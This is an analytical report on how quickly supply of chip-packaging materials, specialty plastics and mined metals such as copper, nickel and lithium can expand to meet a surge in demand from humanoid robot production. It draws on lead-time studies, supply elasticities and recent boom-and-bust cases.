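| Polishing silica, Fuso, Japan | about 20% | decided March 2026 | February 2029 (planned) | 35 months |
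| Photoresist, TOK, Koriyama, Japan | – | decided August 2023 | second half of 2026 (planned) | about 3 years |
| Quartz powder, Mitsubishi Chemical, Japan | about 35% | subsidy approved November 2024 | September 2028 (planned) | 46 months |
| Resin for chipmaking machines, Chemours-Mitsui, Japan | 60% | subsidy approved November 2024 | December 2028 (planned) | 49 months |
| High-purity chemicals, TOK, Kumamoto, Japan | – | land purchase announced February 2022 | June 2026 | 52 months |
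| Photoresist ingredients, Toyo Gosei, Japan | 40% | subsidy approved November 2024 | April 2029 (planned) | 53 months |

These figures are a weak basis for an average. Nearly all the projects are Japanese, most of the dates are planned, and the lead times are measured from different starting points. They also end when supply begins, so reaching full capacity takes longer.

Arkema's project was quick partly because it expanded an existing site in Kentucky, and it finished on time and within budget. TOK's Kumamoto plant took much longer. TOK's 2023 *Notice regarding Establishment of New "Aso Kumamoto Site" of Aso Plant* gave the first half of 2025 as the planned start. TOK finished construction in 2024 but did not begin operating until June 2026, according to its *Notice Regarding the Commencement of Operations at the Aso Kumamoto Site*. TOK gave no reason for the delay, but it had told investors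 that makers of older types of chip were slow to bring idle capacity back into use, so it may have had little need to hurry.

Expanding production of a chemical's ingredients can take longer than expanding production of the chemical itself. JSR formed a joint venture in April 2026 to build a photoresist plant in Taiwan that could open as early as 2028, Tom's Hardware reports. Toyo Gosei, which supplies photoresist ingredients, plans to supply more solvents from September 2027, but more polymers and light-sensitive compounds only from April 2029. If several photoresist makers expanded at once, some of their new plants could open before enough ingredients were available.

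### Gases that depend on other industries

Chip factories also need gases whose supply can't be increased just by building a chemical plant. METI (2024) lists neon, krypton and xenon for lithography and helium for cooling the inside of machines. It warns that Japan depends too heavily on imports of such raw materials and has already had some supply interruptions.

Neon makes up only 18 parts per million of air, so producing one cubic metre means processing about 55,000 cubic metres of air. This is profitable only where a large air-separation plant already runs for another reason, usually to supply oxygen to a steelworks. Gas companies can fit neon recovery equipment to more of these plants, but construction of new plants depends mainly on demand for oxygen. Helium supply also depends on another industry, since most helium comes from natural gas fields. Chipmakers can recycle both gases, which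 may be quicker than finding new supply.

### A plastic with capacity to spare

PEEK is a tough, heat-resistant plastic that can replace metal in some gears and bearings, which makes it attractive for lightweight robots. Its leading maker, the British company Victrex, sold 2,904 tonnes in the year to September 2012 and soon afterwards decided to build a third plant. It also expanded its supply of the main raw material. The plant began operating in April 2015, a little over two years after the decision.

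Victrex decided to build the plant while it still had spare capacity. Its existing plants were running at about 65% of capacity, and the new one would add 70% to that capacity, according to Chemistry World's *Victrex is taking high-performance polymers to the limit*. If sales had stayed the same, Victrex could then have raised output to about 2.6 times its earlier level without building anything more (1.7 / 0.65 ≈ 2.6). A supplier that builds this far ahead of demand can meet a surge almost at once.

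Robots could still use up such a margin. Victrex's *Investment to create a joint-venture for PEEK manufacture in China* (2020) describes a planned plant that would make up to 1,500 tonnes a year and start about two years after the announcement. At 2 kg of PEEK per humanoid, a million robots would need 2,000 tonnes.

### The glass cloth shortage

An advanced processor sits on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the rest of the computer. When the package heats up, an ordinary board expands much more than silicon. Over a width of 5 centimetres, a rise of 200 °C can produce a difference of more than a tenth of a millimetre, enough to warp the package or break its connections. Substrate makers limit this with T-glass, a thin cloth of glass fibres that expands very little. The Japanese company Nittobo makes about 90% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial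 chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*. Nittobo melts the glass at 1,600 to 1,700 °C, draws it into yarn and weaves the yarn into cloth.

Demand for T-glass passed Nittobo's capacity in the second half of 2024, according to ZDNet Korea's *프리스마크 "日닛토보 T-글래스 공급부족 갈수록 커진다"*. Large technology companies visited Nittobo and asked it to invest. TrendForce reports that Nittobo decided that year to build melting furnaces in Taiwan to make more yarn. But it didn't announce its main cloth expansion, a ¥15 billion project in Fukushima, until September 2025, about a year after the shortage began.

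The next delay was construction, which Nittobo's annual securities report (2026) lists as starting in October 2025, with completion planned for December 2026. METI's summary of the project puts the start of supply seven months later, in July 2027. The extra capacity will therefore arrive about three years after the shortage began, with construction taking only 14 months of that time.

Nittobo doubted that the AI boom would last long enough to justify a drastic expansion, according to CNews, a Russian site relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report. It also had reason to hesitate because it had misjudged demand in an earlier expansion for 5G equipment, although the added capacity later proved valuable for AI chips, according to Toyo Keizai's *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり* (2026).

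Buyers had few good options in the meantime. They paid 20 to 30% more for T-glass, and delivery times for copper-clad boards made with such cloth rose from the usual 8 to 10 weeks to more than 20. Makers of AI and memory chips sought long-term contracts for substrates. Buyers also tested cloth from other suppliers, but in early 2026 Nittobo's rivals together had less capacity than Nittobo, and their cloth was of lower quality.

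Nittobo can add output sooner by using another company's looms, while keeping control of the glass recipe. In November 2025 it hired the Taiwanese company Nan Ya Plastics to weave some of its special glass, and Nan Ya expects to weave 20% of Nittobo's specialty cloth by 2027, according to TrendForce.

The Fukushima project probably won't end the shortage. It would triple output of T-glass for the most advanced processors only if Nittobo used all the new capacity for that product. In November 2026 the company added another ¥20 billion to its plans, aiming for 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). At that rate, capacity would double about every 2.2 years, close to ASML's planned rate for EUV machines.

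Robots need little T-glass. If each main processor used 100 square centimetres of cloth, a million robots would need 10,000 square metres. ZDNet Korea puts Nittobo's capacity at 500,000 square metres, probably per month, but even if that figure is annual, the robots would need only 2% of it. A robot maker's main difficulty would be getting even this small amount while much larger buyers hold long-term contracts. Microcontrollers generally use ordinary glass cloth, which is easier to expand. China Jushi opened a plant in March 2026 that can make 390 million metres of electronic cloth a year, and two months later announced a line for another 320 million, according to Yicai's *China Jushi to Invest USD653 Million in Expanding PCB Raw Materials Output* (2026).

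## How long does it take to open a new mine?

A new mine takes about 16 years on average from discovery of the deposit to first output, but construction takes only two to three of those years. A company that has finished its engineering studies usually needs about four more years to open the mine, and longer to reach the planned rate of production. Those four years matter most in a demand shock, because many known deposits remain unmined. But most of these deposits still need studies and permits, which can add anything from a few years to decades.

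Robots would use little of most metals at first. If each humanoid contained 10 kg of copper, building a million a year would take 10,000 tonnes, less than 0.1% of the roughly 23 million tonnes that the world's mines produce annually. Building 100 million a year would take about 4%.

### From the first drill hole to full output

Explorers map rocks, test soil and measure small changes in the Earth's magnetic field, then drill where the results look promising. Even so, between January 2021 and July 2026, only 27% of copper holes in the United States and 20% in Australia gave significant results, according to *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) by the data company S&P Global. S&P Global dates a copper discovery from the first drilling programme that finds ore potentially worth mining, so its lead times leave out the years of searching before that.

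The company then drills many more holes to measure how much ore there is and how rich it is. This can take years and sometimes costs over a billion dollars, according to *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024), an S&P Global study that the US National Mining Association supported.

Engineers use the results to design the pit or tunnels, test ways of separating the metal from the rock, and plan for power, water and waste. They do this in several rounds. The last round, the feasibility study, produces cost estimates accurate enough for lenders to rely on.

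Permitting can overlap with this work. It takes seven to ten years in the United States and about two in Canada and Australia, according to Manalo (2023), an analyst at S&P Global. But Bonakdarpour and colleagues write that environmental studies and talks with local people may take as long in Canada as in the United States, but that Canadian projects more reliably reach production. African governments take two to three years on average to grant a mining licence, according to the World Bank's *From Commodity Discovery to Production* (2016).

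The company also has to raise money, often billions of dollars for a large mine. Crews then strip away the rock above the ore or sink shafts, and build a processing plant, waste storage and often a road and a power line.

The table gives the average length of these stages in years. The first four rows come from Bonakdarpour and colleagues and cover mines that opened between 2002 and 2023. The last row comes from the IEA's *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2022) and covers 35 leading projects that opened between 2010 and 2019.

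| Mines | Discovery to end of studies | End of studies to start of construction | Construction to first output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 127 mines | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| Gold (70 mines) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Copper (34 mines) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel (13 mines) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| IEA's 35 projects | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 16.9 |

The IEA based its analysis largely on S&P Global's data, so the close match is not independent confirmation. The IEA's text gives a total of 16.5 years, slightly less than the sum of its stages. It also gives four to five years for "the construction phase", which includes 1.8 years of planning before work starts on site.

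These totals exclude ramp-up, so they understate how long a new mine takes to reach full capacity. Mines often need around ten years to reach their planned rate, according to The Assay, a trade publication summarising a report on battery supply chains. That is far longer than a chip fab's ramp-up, and may partly reflect mines that companies build in phases. Separating the effect of phased construction from slow ramp-up would require data on individual mines.

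### Why published averages range from 12 to 29 years

S&P Global's latest study of lead times, by Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, covers 232 mines and projects. The 203 operating mines took 14 years on average from discovery. The other 29 have not opened, and Manalo expects them to take nearly 30 years, using the owners' planned opening dates or estimates. Together they give the 16-year average:

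(203 × 14 + 29 × 30) / 232 = 16

*Time delay between discovery and development* (2017), by the mining consultancy MinEx Consulting, covers a much larger set of 4,676 discoveries since 1950, excluding bulk materials such as iron ore. Companies had turned 2,120 of them into mines, an average of 12.4 years after discovery.

The table compares these figures with other averages that often appear in discussions of mining.

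| Average | Source | What the sample contains |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4 years | MinEx Consulting | 2,120 mines at deposits discovered since 1950 |
| 14 years | Manalo, 2026 | 203 mines with both discovery and opening between 1990 and 2025 |
| 15.7 years | Manalo, 2023 | 127 mines that opened in 2002–2023, with discovery in 1980 or later |
| 16 years | Manalo, 2026 | the 203 mines plus 29 unopened projects |
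| 17.5 years, copper | S&P Global | copper projects in its latest lead-time study, probably including unopened ones |
| 24.1 years, copper | Bonakdarpour and colleagues | copper projects among 268 mines, including unopened ones |
| almost 29 years, US | Bonakdarpour and colleagues | 13 US projects, of which three had opened |

The American figure is the least reliable. The three open mines took 13 years on average, so the ten unopened projects must average about 34 years to bring the overall average to 29. Bonakdarpour and colleagues assumed an opening date of 2030 for projects that had none planned. A year later, *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) gave an average of 19.1 years for the United States. S&P Global has published American averages of 13, 19 and 29 years since 2023, which differ mainly because they cover different projects.

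Adding unopened projects raises the average because many quick projects have already opened and are no longer in that group. Estimating the usual length of a hospital stay from the patients in the wards today would be the same mistake, because people who stay for months are more likely to be there on any given day than people who stay one night.

Counting only mines that have opened creates the opposite error, because it leaves out the slowest projects until they open. A better measure is the share of all discoveries that become mines within a set time. Companies develop fewer than 15% of copper discoveries and 30% of gold discoveries within 20 years, according to MinEx Consulting's *Are we finding enough copper and gold to meet our future needs?* Many of the rest never become mines.

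### Has the lead time really grown fivefold?

In his 2026 study, Manalo writes that the lead time of nearly 30 years for unopened projects is five times that of the 1990s. This compares mostly slow projects with mines that opened. The 1990s figure, about six years, is also too low. The sample contains only deposits discovered since 1990, so any mine in it that opened by the end of 1999 must have taken less than ten years.

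A small example shows how much difference such a cut-off can make. Suppose explorers find three deposits every year, decade after decade. One always becomes a mine after 5 years, one after 15 and one after 25, so the true average is always 15 years. If an analyst counts only deposits discovered since 1990, the average seems to rise:

| Mines that opened in | Lead times in the sample | Average |
|---|---|---|
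| 1995–2004 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 2005–2014 | 5 and 15 years | 10 years |
| 2015–2024 | 5, 15 and 25 years | 15 years |

Slower mines also opened in the 1990s, but the analyst leaves them out because they were discovered before 1990. The average triples even though mining has not slowed down.

In 2025, Manalo reported a similar rise, from about 6 years for mines that opened in the 1990s to 17.8 years for those that opened between 2020 and 2024. A cut-off of this kind probably explains much of the increase, although it can't have been exactly 1990, because the sample included a few Russian deposits from the late 1980s.

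Samples with earlier cut-offs show a smaller rise. Manalo (2024) found that the average rose about 40%, from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–2009 to 17.9 years for those that opened in 2020–2023. Crux Investor, an investment site that repeats S&P Global's figures, gives averages of 16.4 years for 2010–2014 and 17.5 years for 2015–2019. Most of the increase came by 2010–2014, and the average has risen by only a year and a half since. Part of this rise may also be artificial, because if Manalo (2024) kept the 1980 cut-off that Manalo used in 2023, a mine in the sample that opened in 2005 could have taken at most 25 years.

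MinEx Consulting avoided the problem by grouping deposits by decade of discovery and calculating what share of each group had become mines after a given number of years. It still found a slowdown. A smaller share of recent discoveries become mines, and the average delay has grown to about 20 years, roughly 60% above the average for all discoveries since 1950. Lead times have probably increased substantially, but much less than fivefold.

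The World Bank used MinEx's own data on gold and copper but reached the opposite conclusion, that average lead times "have fallen sharply in recent decades". The data ended in 2015, which could explain the fall, because a deposit discovered in 2005 could have a known lead time only if its mine opened within ten years. The World Bank's main analysis deals with this by estimating each deposit's chance of entering production in a given year, which also uses information from undeveloped deposits.

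### How much of the time is spent waiting

The 12 years or so before the end of a feasibility study include periods when nobody is working on the deposit. Lead times for the 127 mines in Manalo's 2023 study ranged from 6 to 32 years, so an easy deposit can pass through every stage in six years. Other mines take longer partly because their geology is difficult, but much of the remaining extra time is spent waiting.

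One third of the copper discoveries in the World Bank's study took 30 years or more to reach production, compared with 4.5% of gold discoveries. Copper mines tend to be more complex and need more infrastructure, so their owners are more likely to delay building until prices rise. Since 2000, rising copper prices at the time of discovery may have shortened lead times in low-income countries by two to three years.

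Funding problems can delay a mine even after its studies are complete. The feasibility study for the Bystrinskoye copper mine in Russia was finished in 2011, but the mine opened only in 2018, after several delays in securing funds, according to Manalo. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 12 years to reach production after its studies ended, for similar reasons.

MinEx Consulting's *Key issues affecting the time delay between discovery and development* (2014) attributed 23% of delays to copper projects over the previous two years to cost overruns, 21% to poor economics, 15% to a lack of infrastructure and 15% to social issues. A lasting rise in metal prices would help most with the first two, which together accounted for 44% of the delays.

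Higher prices may not help with permits or court cases, which Manalo considers the main cause of delay for mines due to open in 2026 or later. In June 2025 Ecuador granted an environmental licence for the Loma Larga gold project, which is near an important source of water. The government withdrew it four months later, after protests by farmers, Indigenous groups and local authorities. The project now has no clear path to construction.

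Projects in low-risk countries reach production 30 to 40% faster, according to MinEx Consulting. Strict rules can still slow projects in stable countries. North American Mining's *U.S. mine development timeline abysmal* reports that Ghana, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Laos had some of the shortest lead times in a 2024 study by Bonakdarpour and colleagues, at roughly 10 to 15 years. Canada averaged 27 years in the same study, although its figure includes many projects that have not opened.

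### A slow mine and three faster ones

The Resolution copper project in Arizona shows how legal delays can also hold up technical work. Explorers discovered the deposit in 1995. Part of the land was federal and included Oak Flat, a site sacred to Apache people. Resolution Copper (2026), a joint venture of the project's owners, Rio Tinto and BHP, reports that Congress authorised a land exchange in December 2014 but that the companies did not complete it until March 2026, after an appeals court rejected requests to stop it.

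Until then, Rio Tinto could not drill about 30% of the deposit, according to Miningmx's *Rio Tinto eyes Arizona copper mine by mid-2030s*. *Rio Tinto approves $144 million investment to advance Resolution Copper project* (Smith, 2026) reported that the company approved another $144 million in November 2026 for feasibility studies and final design, but not for building the mine. The project also needs state permits for water, air and mining waste.

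Rio Tinto is aiming to open the mine in the mid-2030s, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Rio Tinto injects $144M into Resolution Copper after land battle win*. If it opens in 2035, it will have taken 40 years from discovery. More than 11 of those years passed between the law and the land exchange, and about nine years of studies, permitting and construction remain after the exchange. The ore lies 1.5 to 2.1 km underground, so Resolution would take longer than most mines to build even without opposition.

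The Eagle nickel and copper mine in Michigan took 12 years to go from discovery in 2002 to production in 2014. S&P Global cites it as an example of fast permitting because the state approved it in 2007, just over a year after the company finished its feasibility study. But the mine took about eight years to go from the end of its studies to production, twice the average for the 127 mines in S&P Global's data, and opponents challenged the permit in court during that time. Eagle was quick overall because discovery to feasibility took only about four years, compared with the usual 12.

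Some mines have opened even faster. Sandfire Resources discovered the DeGrussa copper deposit in Western Australia in 2009 and began producing copper concentrate in 2012. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ivanhoe Mines discovered the Kakula copper deposit in 2016 and opened a mine there in 2021. Both deposits contained unusually rich ore, which made it easier to justify building quickly. Kakula also lies next to Kamoa, a deposit that Ivanhoe had found in 2008, so the company already knew the area and had staff there. A company can move this fast when it has good ore, money and government approval, but few projects have all three.

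### How long it takes when the deposit is already known

A demand shock would not have to wait for new discoveries. S&P Global lists 263 major copper deposits discovered between 1990 and 2025, and 165 of them have yet to enter production. How quickly they could do so depends on how far their owners have got:

- 17 are under construction or preparing for production. Construction takes a little over two years on average, so many of these could open within that time.
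- 13 appear to have finished feasibility studies without starting construction. Using S&P Global's averages for copper, they would need 1.4 years to reach a construction decision and 2.4 years to build, or almost four years in all.
- 135 have not finished feasibility studies. They need those four years plus whatever time remains for drilling, studies and permits.

The 1.4 years between studies and construction are mostly spent on finance and remaining permits, so strong demand might shorten this stage. Construction involves more physical work and is harder to speed up. The IEA has said major greenfield copper projects typically take at least five years to enter production, according to BusinessLIVE's *Green-transition minerals to meet 2030 goal, but risks ahead* (2023). That is a reasonable minimum for projects whose studies are nearly complete. Projects at an earlier stage could easily take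 ten years, and projects that face strong local opposition may never open.

If robot makers' demand for a metal doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold in four years but more than 65,000-fold in 16. Using the full 16 years as the response time would greatly overstate the delay for deposits that are ready to build, but four years is too short for many known deposits, since more than 80% of the unmined copper deposits on S&P Global's list still lack a finished feasibility study. Mining companies could complete more of those studies before demand rises, much as Harmonic Drive Systems put up a factory building before it needed the machines. Expansions of existing mines, restarts and scrap could also add metal sooner.

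## How much more metal could come sooner, without new discoveries?

Producers could probably raise world copper output by a few per cent in a year, and by 10% within several years, without finding any new deposits. Output of some other metals can grow much faster. World lithium output more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, and Indonesia's nickel output nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024. Both increases came mainly from known deposits, and in both cases the price collapsed.

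### Sources of extra metal, from fastest to slowest

Warehouse stocks are the quickest source, because they can reach buyers in days or weeks. In late March 2026, London Metal Exchange warehouses held 282,792 tonnes of nickel, according to Investing News Network's *Nickel Prices Slip on Rumored Indonesia Quota Hike Despite Official Denial* (2026). That is about four weeks of world mine output. If buyers wanted 10% more nickel than mines produced, these stocks would cover the difference for about 40 weeks.

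Some mines also stockpile ore they have dug but not yet processed. Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Minerals*, studied production at 318 mines. In about a quarter of the records they checked for stockpiling, the amounts of ore mined and processed in a year differed, typically by around 9%.

A working mine can often raise its output within a year. It can run its mill for more hours, postpone maintenance, dig its richest ore first, or expand the equipment that limits production. Postponing maintenance and digging the richest ore first are less useful because they reduce output later. The Kamoa-Kakula copper mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo raised its processing capacity by 21% between early 2022 and early 2023.

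How much a mine raises output can depend as much on its owners' decisions as on engineering. Vertier and colleagues found that, a year after a price rise, mines with a single owner had raised output by about 1% for each 1% increase in price, while mines with several owners showed no clear response.

Some mines need only government permission to produce more. Indonesia limits how much ore each nickel mine may produce, and for 2026 it cut the quota of Weda Bay, the world's largest nickel mine, from 42 million tonnes to 12 million, according to The Business Times' *World’s biggest nickel mine in Indonesia told to cut output* (2026). Weda Bay used up its quota and stopped production in May. With a larger quota, it could restore much of the lost output within months, because the pits and equipment already exist.

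Restarting an idle mine usually takes between six months and two years. Wodgina, a lithium mine in Western Australia, closed in 2019 when prices were low. In October 2021 its owners decided to reopen it, and they produced their first concentrate seven months later. Wodgina had a nearly new processing plant, but a mine that has flooded or lost its permits can take several years to restart. Low nickel prices have recently closed mines in Australia and New Caledonia, and some could reopen if prices recovered for long enough.

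Scrap supplies about a third of the copper the world uses. When prices rise, dealers sell what they have in their yards within weeks, but collecting much more takes longer because most copper is in buildings, cables and machines that are still in use. In 2021, when copper hit a record price, China's imports of copper scrap rose by about 80%. New import rules explain part of that increase. World supply grew far less, because other countries would have recycled much of that scrap anyway.

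A fast-growing robot industry would get little metal from its own old robots. If production doubles every year and each robot lasts five years, only 1/32 as many robots wear out each year as are built. Even recycling all their metal would supply only about 3% of what the new robots need.

Expanding an existing mine typically takes two to four years. The Julong (Qulong) copper mine in Tibet received approval for its second phase in early 2024 and opened it in January 2026, more than doubling the ore it can process each day. Mining companies increasingly prefer such projects. In 2025 they spent 43% of their copper exploration budgets around existing mines and 25% searching new ground, according to S&P Global. More than 60% of the yearly increase in discovered copper came from deposits linked to existing mines.

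The slowest of these sources is a new mine at a known deposit. A copper deposit with finished studies takes almost four years on average to reach production, but simpler projects can be quicker. In December 2021 the Chinese company Huayou Cobalt agreed to buy the Arcadia lithium deposit in Zimbabwe, which already had a feasibility study. Trial production began 15 months later, in March 2023.

### How strongly supply responds to price

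The price elasticity of supply is the percentage rise in output that follows a 1% rise in price over a stated period. If copper has an elasticity of 0.4 over one year, a 10% higher price leads producers to make 4% more copper that year than they otherwise would have.

Estimating how much mines raise output when prices rise is difficult because output also affects price. A strike at a large mine lowers output and raises the price, so a simple comparison could suggest that high prices discourage mining. Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer (2022), in *Energy Transition Metals*, tried to isolate price rises caused by stronger demand for a particular metal. They looked for years in which a metal's price and output rose while world economic activity weakened, and also used known events, such as the stainless steel boom that raised nickel prices in 1988. Their data start in 1879 for copper and 1955 for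 lithium.

Vertier and colleagues used a similar method to identify demand shocks, but measured the response of individual mines between 2000 and 2019. The table compares the two sets of elasticities. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically different from zero.

| Metal | Boer and colleagues: same year | Boer and colleagues: after 20 years | Vertier and colleagues: after 1 year | Vertier and colleagues: after 5 years |
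|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.75* | 1.67 |
| Nickel | 0.70 | 1.44 | 0.89* | 2.84 |
| Cobalt | 0.33 | 0.86 | –0.20* | 2.16* |
| Lithium | 1.25 | 2.01 | – | – |

Vertier and colleagues found an average elasticity of about 0.5 after one year across eight metals. Their results for individual metals are much less certain. Nickel output responded clearly only after three years, and 40% of the nickel records came from Canada, so they are weak evidence about Indonesia. Because the study follows existing mines, it also mostly leaves out metal from new ones.

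Lithium's same-year elasticity of 1.25 looks too high. Boer and colleagues note that lithium prices more than doubled in 2017 and output rose by over 80%. But two Australian mines, Mount Marion and Mount Cattlin, shipped their first concentrate early that year. Their owners must have committed to them before 2017, so part of the increase was a response to earlier prices.

Mineral output may also react less to price than it used to. Capliez, Grekou and colleagues (2026) found this in *What Drives Mineral Commodity Prices?*, a study of up to 65 minerals over more than a century, although they also found that the reaction now lasts longer. They suggest that long lead times and high adjustment costs are part of the reason.

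### The price of 10% more copper

Dividing the extra output by the elasticity gives the price rise needed to bring it about. With the estimates from Boer and colleagues, 10% more copper requires:

- in the same year, 10% / 0.40 = 25%
- after 20 years, 10% / 0.86 ≈ 12%

The elasticity over ten years should lie between these two values, so the price would have to rise by 12 to 25%. Bogmans, Pescatori and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Prices*, used country-level data and found that copper supply hardly responds to a price change in the same year. Their estimate of the elasticity rises to 0.58 after one year and 0.94 after five, which implies price rises of 17% and 11%.

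Other versions of the calculation by Boer and colleagues give much larger price rises. When they start the data in 1955, or measure economic activity by GDP or industrial production instead of shipping rates, the same-year elasticity falls to between 0.13 and 0.24, so the price would have to rise by 42 to 77%. The 20-year elasticity falls to between 0.20 and 0.32, so the price would have to rise by 31 to 50%.

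Even these figures may be too optimistic for the first year. In Vertier and colleagues' data, demand shocks typically moved the copper price by only about 3% a year, so applying the elasticities to a 25% rise extrapolates far beyond that range. Mines that already run their mills day and night can't add 10% just because the price rises. World copper output has grown by about 2.5% a year since 1990, and an extra 10% in one year would be four times that, on top of normal growth.

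Robot makers would need world copper production to rise by 10% only if they built about 230 million humanoids a year. They could also afford to outbid other buyers. At $12,000 a tonne, the 10 kg of copper in one humanoid costs $120, so a 50% price rise would add $60 to a robot whose parts cost at least $30,000.

The price would not need to bring forth all of the extra copper from mines, because other buyers would use less. Bogmans and colleagues estimate that a 1% price rise cuts copper use by 0.48% after a year, though this figure is too uncertain to rule out no effect at all. Suppose robot makers suddenly wanted an amount equal to 10% of world output. If both estimates are right, the price would rise by about 9% after a year:

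10% / (0.58 + 0.48) ≈ 9%

Producers would supply a little over half of the extra copper, and the rest would come from other buyers.

### Two fast booms

The table shows mine output in tonnes of contained metal, based on US Geological Survey estimates. The lithium figures leave out the small American output.

| Year | Nickel, Indonesia | Nickel, world | Lithium, world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 770,000 | 2.5 million | 83,000 |
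| 2021 | 1.0 million | 2.7 million | 107,000 |
| 2022 | 1.6 million | 3.3 million | 146,000 |
| 2023 | 2.0 million | 3.8 million | 204,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 3.7 million | 240,000 |

Indonesian nickel output doubled about every 2.6 years over this period, and world lithium output grew at the same pace from 2021 to 2024. These are among the fastest increases in mining, but if robot production doubled every year, demand would still grow faster than supply once robots used a large share of either metal. Robots are a long way from using that much lithium. A million humanoids with 3 kilowatt-hour batteries, each containing roughly 0.3 kg of lithium, would need about 300 tonnes, a little over 0.1% of 2024 output.

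Indonesia's nickel lies close to the surface, and companies had known about many of the deposits for decades. Explorers found the Weda Bay deposit in the 1990s, but it remained undeveloped until the Chinese steelmaker Tsingshan joined the project in 2017. Construction of the industrial park there began in August 2018, and the first smelter started up 20 months later, in April 2020.

Chinese companies repeatedly built the same design of smelter. A rotating kiln dries and heats the ore, and an electric furnace melts it into nickel pig iron, a cheap alloy for stainless steel. The smelters stand in large industrial parks with their own ports and coal power stations, so each new line needs little new infrastructure. Indonesia encouraged the companies by banning exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 and approving land and power stations quickly. According to Investing News Network, Chinese smelting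 firms have invested tens of billions of dollars there since the ban. Some of the growth in the table came from smelters that companies had started before the ban.

Lithium supply responded to price more directly. Lithium carbonate in China rose from about 50,000 yuan a tonne at the start of 2021 to almost 600,000 in November 2022. Boer and colleagues attribute lithium's short lead times to brine, salty water pumped from underground, which takes up to seven years to bring into production. But much of the recent growth came from hard rock in Australia, China and Zimbabwe, where plants crush the ore and separate out the lithium minerals with standard equipment. Chinese battery suppliers provided money and builders and took most of the output. Zimbabwe produced almost no lithium in 2021 and about 22,000 tonnes in 2024.

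Both booms ended in oversupply. The lithium price fell to about 100,000 yuan by the end of 2023. In January 2024 the Australian company Core Lithium stopped mining at Finniss, which had produced its first concentrate less than a year earlier. Nickel prices fell for two years as Indonesian supply grew, and output in the rest of the world dropped by more than 200,000 tonnes between 2020 and 2024. Nickel demand was also weaker than producers had expected, because many electric-car makers switched to batteries without nickel.

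Indonesia has since tried to raise the nickel price by restricting ore. Its mining quotas for 2026 total about 260 to 270 million tonnes, down from 379 million in 2025, according to Reuters' *Indonesian nickel miner group says 2026 production quota additions to be granted* (2026). The real cut is smaller because mines produced only 320 million tonnes in 2025, less than their quotas allowed. They had produced 174 million by 1 September 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Indonesia's nickel ore production reached 173.79 million mt as of Sept* (2026). At that pace, output for 2026 will be about 19% lower than in 2025.

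The restrictions raised the price only briefly. By February nickel had risen more than 20% since mid-December, to about $17,700 a tonne, helped by a rally in other metals (Free Malaysia Today, *Nickel extends gains as Indonesia reaffirms sharp mining cuts*, 2026). On 2 October it fell to $15,510, its lowest of the year, and the government was by then considering a halt to new smelters (Juwita, *Indonesia mulls nickel smelter moratorium as global supply swells*, 2026). If demand suddenly rose, Indonesia could probably restore the lost ore within months by raising the quotas.

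The rapid expansion also harmed the environment and people. Smelting nickel with coal power emits roughly 50 tonnes or more of carbon dioxide per tonne of metal, several times as much as producing it from the sulphide ores common in Canada and Russia. At Weda Bay, the government took control of 148 hectares over a breach of the mine's forestry permit, and the fine could reach three trillion rupiah, or about $180 million. An explosion at a smelter in Morowali, another nickel park, killed 21 people in December 2023. In China, officials in the lithium centre of Yichun stopped some refining in late 2022 while they investigated river pollution.

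Copper production probably can't expand the way Indonesia's nickel production did. Most new copper ore is poorer and deeper than Indonesia's nickel ore, and the average depth of copper drilling has increased by nearly half since 2010, to about 600 metres, according to S&P Global. BloombergNEF's *Transition Metals Outlook 2026* (2026) forecasts enough supply capacity for most metals through 2050, but not for copper, which it estimates needs another $332 billion of investment.

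### Metals that come as by-products

Most cobalt comes from mines whose main product is copper or nickel. Such a mine might sell $900 million of copper and $100 million of cobalt a year. Doubling the cobalt price would raise its revenue by only 10%, which is rarely enough to justify a larger pit and processing plant, while doubling the copper price would raise it by 90%. The owner will therefore plan expansions around copper, and any extra cobalt will come as a by-product.

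Vertier and colleagues compared how a mine's output of secondary metals responded to those metals' own prices and to the price of its main metal. Only the main metal's price had a significant effect. Dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, has a similar problem.

Cobalt's link to copper and nickel production can also lead to oversupply. Cobalt's price fell by about three quarters between spring 2022 and early 2025, but world output kept rising because copper and nickel producers continued to expand. The Democratic Republic of Congo, by far the largest cobalt producer, suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas.

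Cobalt supply has some flexibility of its own, which may help explain why Boer and colleagues found a positive elasticity. Plants can recover more of the cobalt in their ore, Morocco has a mine that produces mainly cobalt, and small-scale miners in Congo dig more when the price is high. These sources are too small to support a large, lasting increase. Battery makers have found it easier to avoid cobalt, mainly by using lithium iron phosphate, which contains neither cobalt nor nickel. Those batteries weigh more for the same energy, which is a greater drawback in a walking robot than in a car.

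### Aluminium in place of copper

Aluminium can replace copper in many cables and windings, and its ore is far more abundant. It has 61% of copper's conductivity, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to conduct as well. Aluminium is only about a third as dense, so the thicker wire still weighs about half as much.

This makes aluminium attractive for power lines, where the extra thickness hardly matters, and most overhead transmission lines already use it. It is less suitable for motors, because the thicker wire needs more space between the stator's teeth. The motor therefore needs more steel, which makes it about 1.3 times as large and heavy for the same output. If a humanoid has 28 joint motors that average 300 grams, switching to aluminium adds about 2.5 kg. That is far less than the 17 kg added by switching to ferrite magnets, but the larger motors may not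 fit inside a slim arm or a hand.

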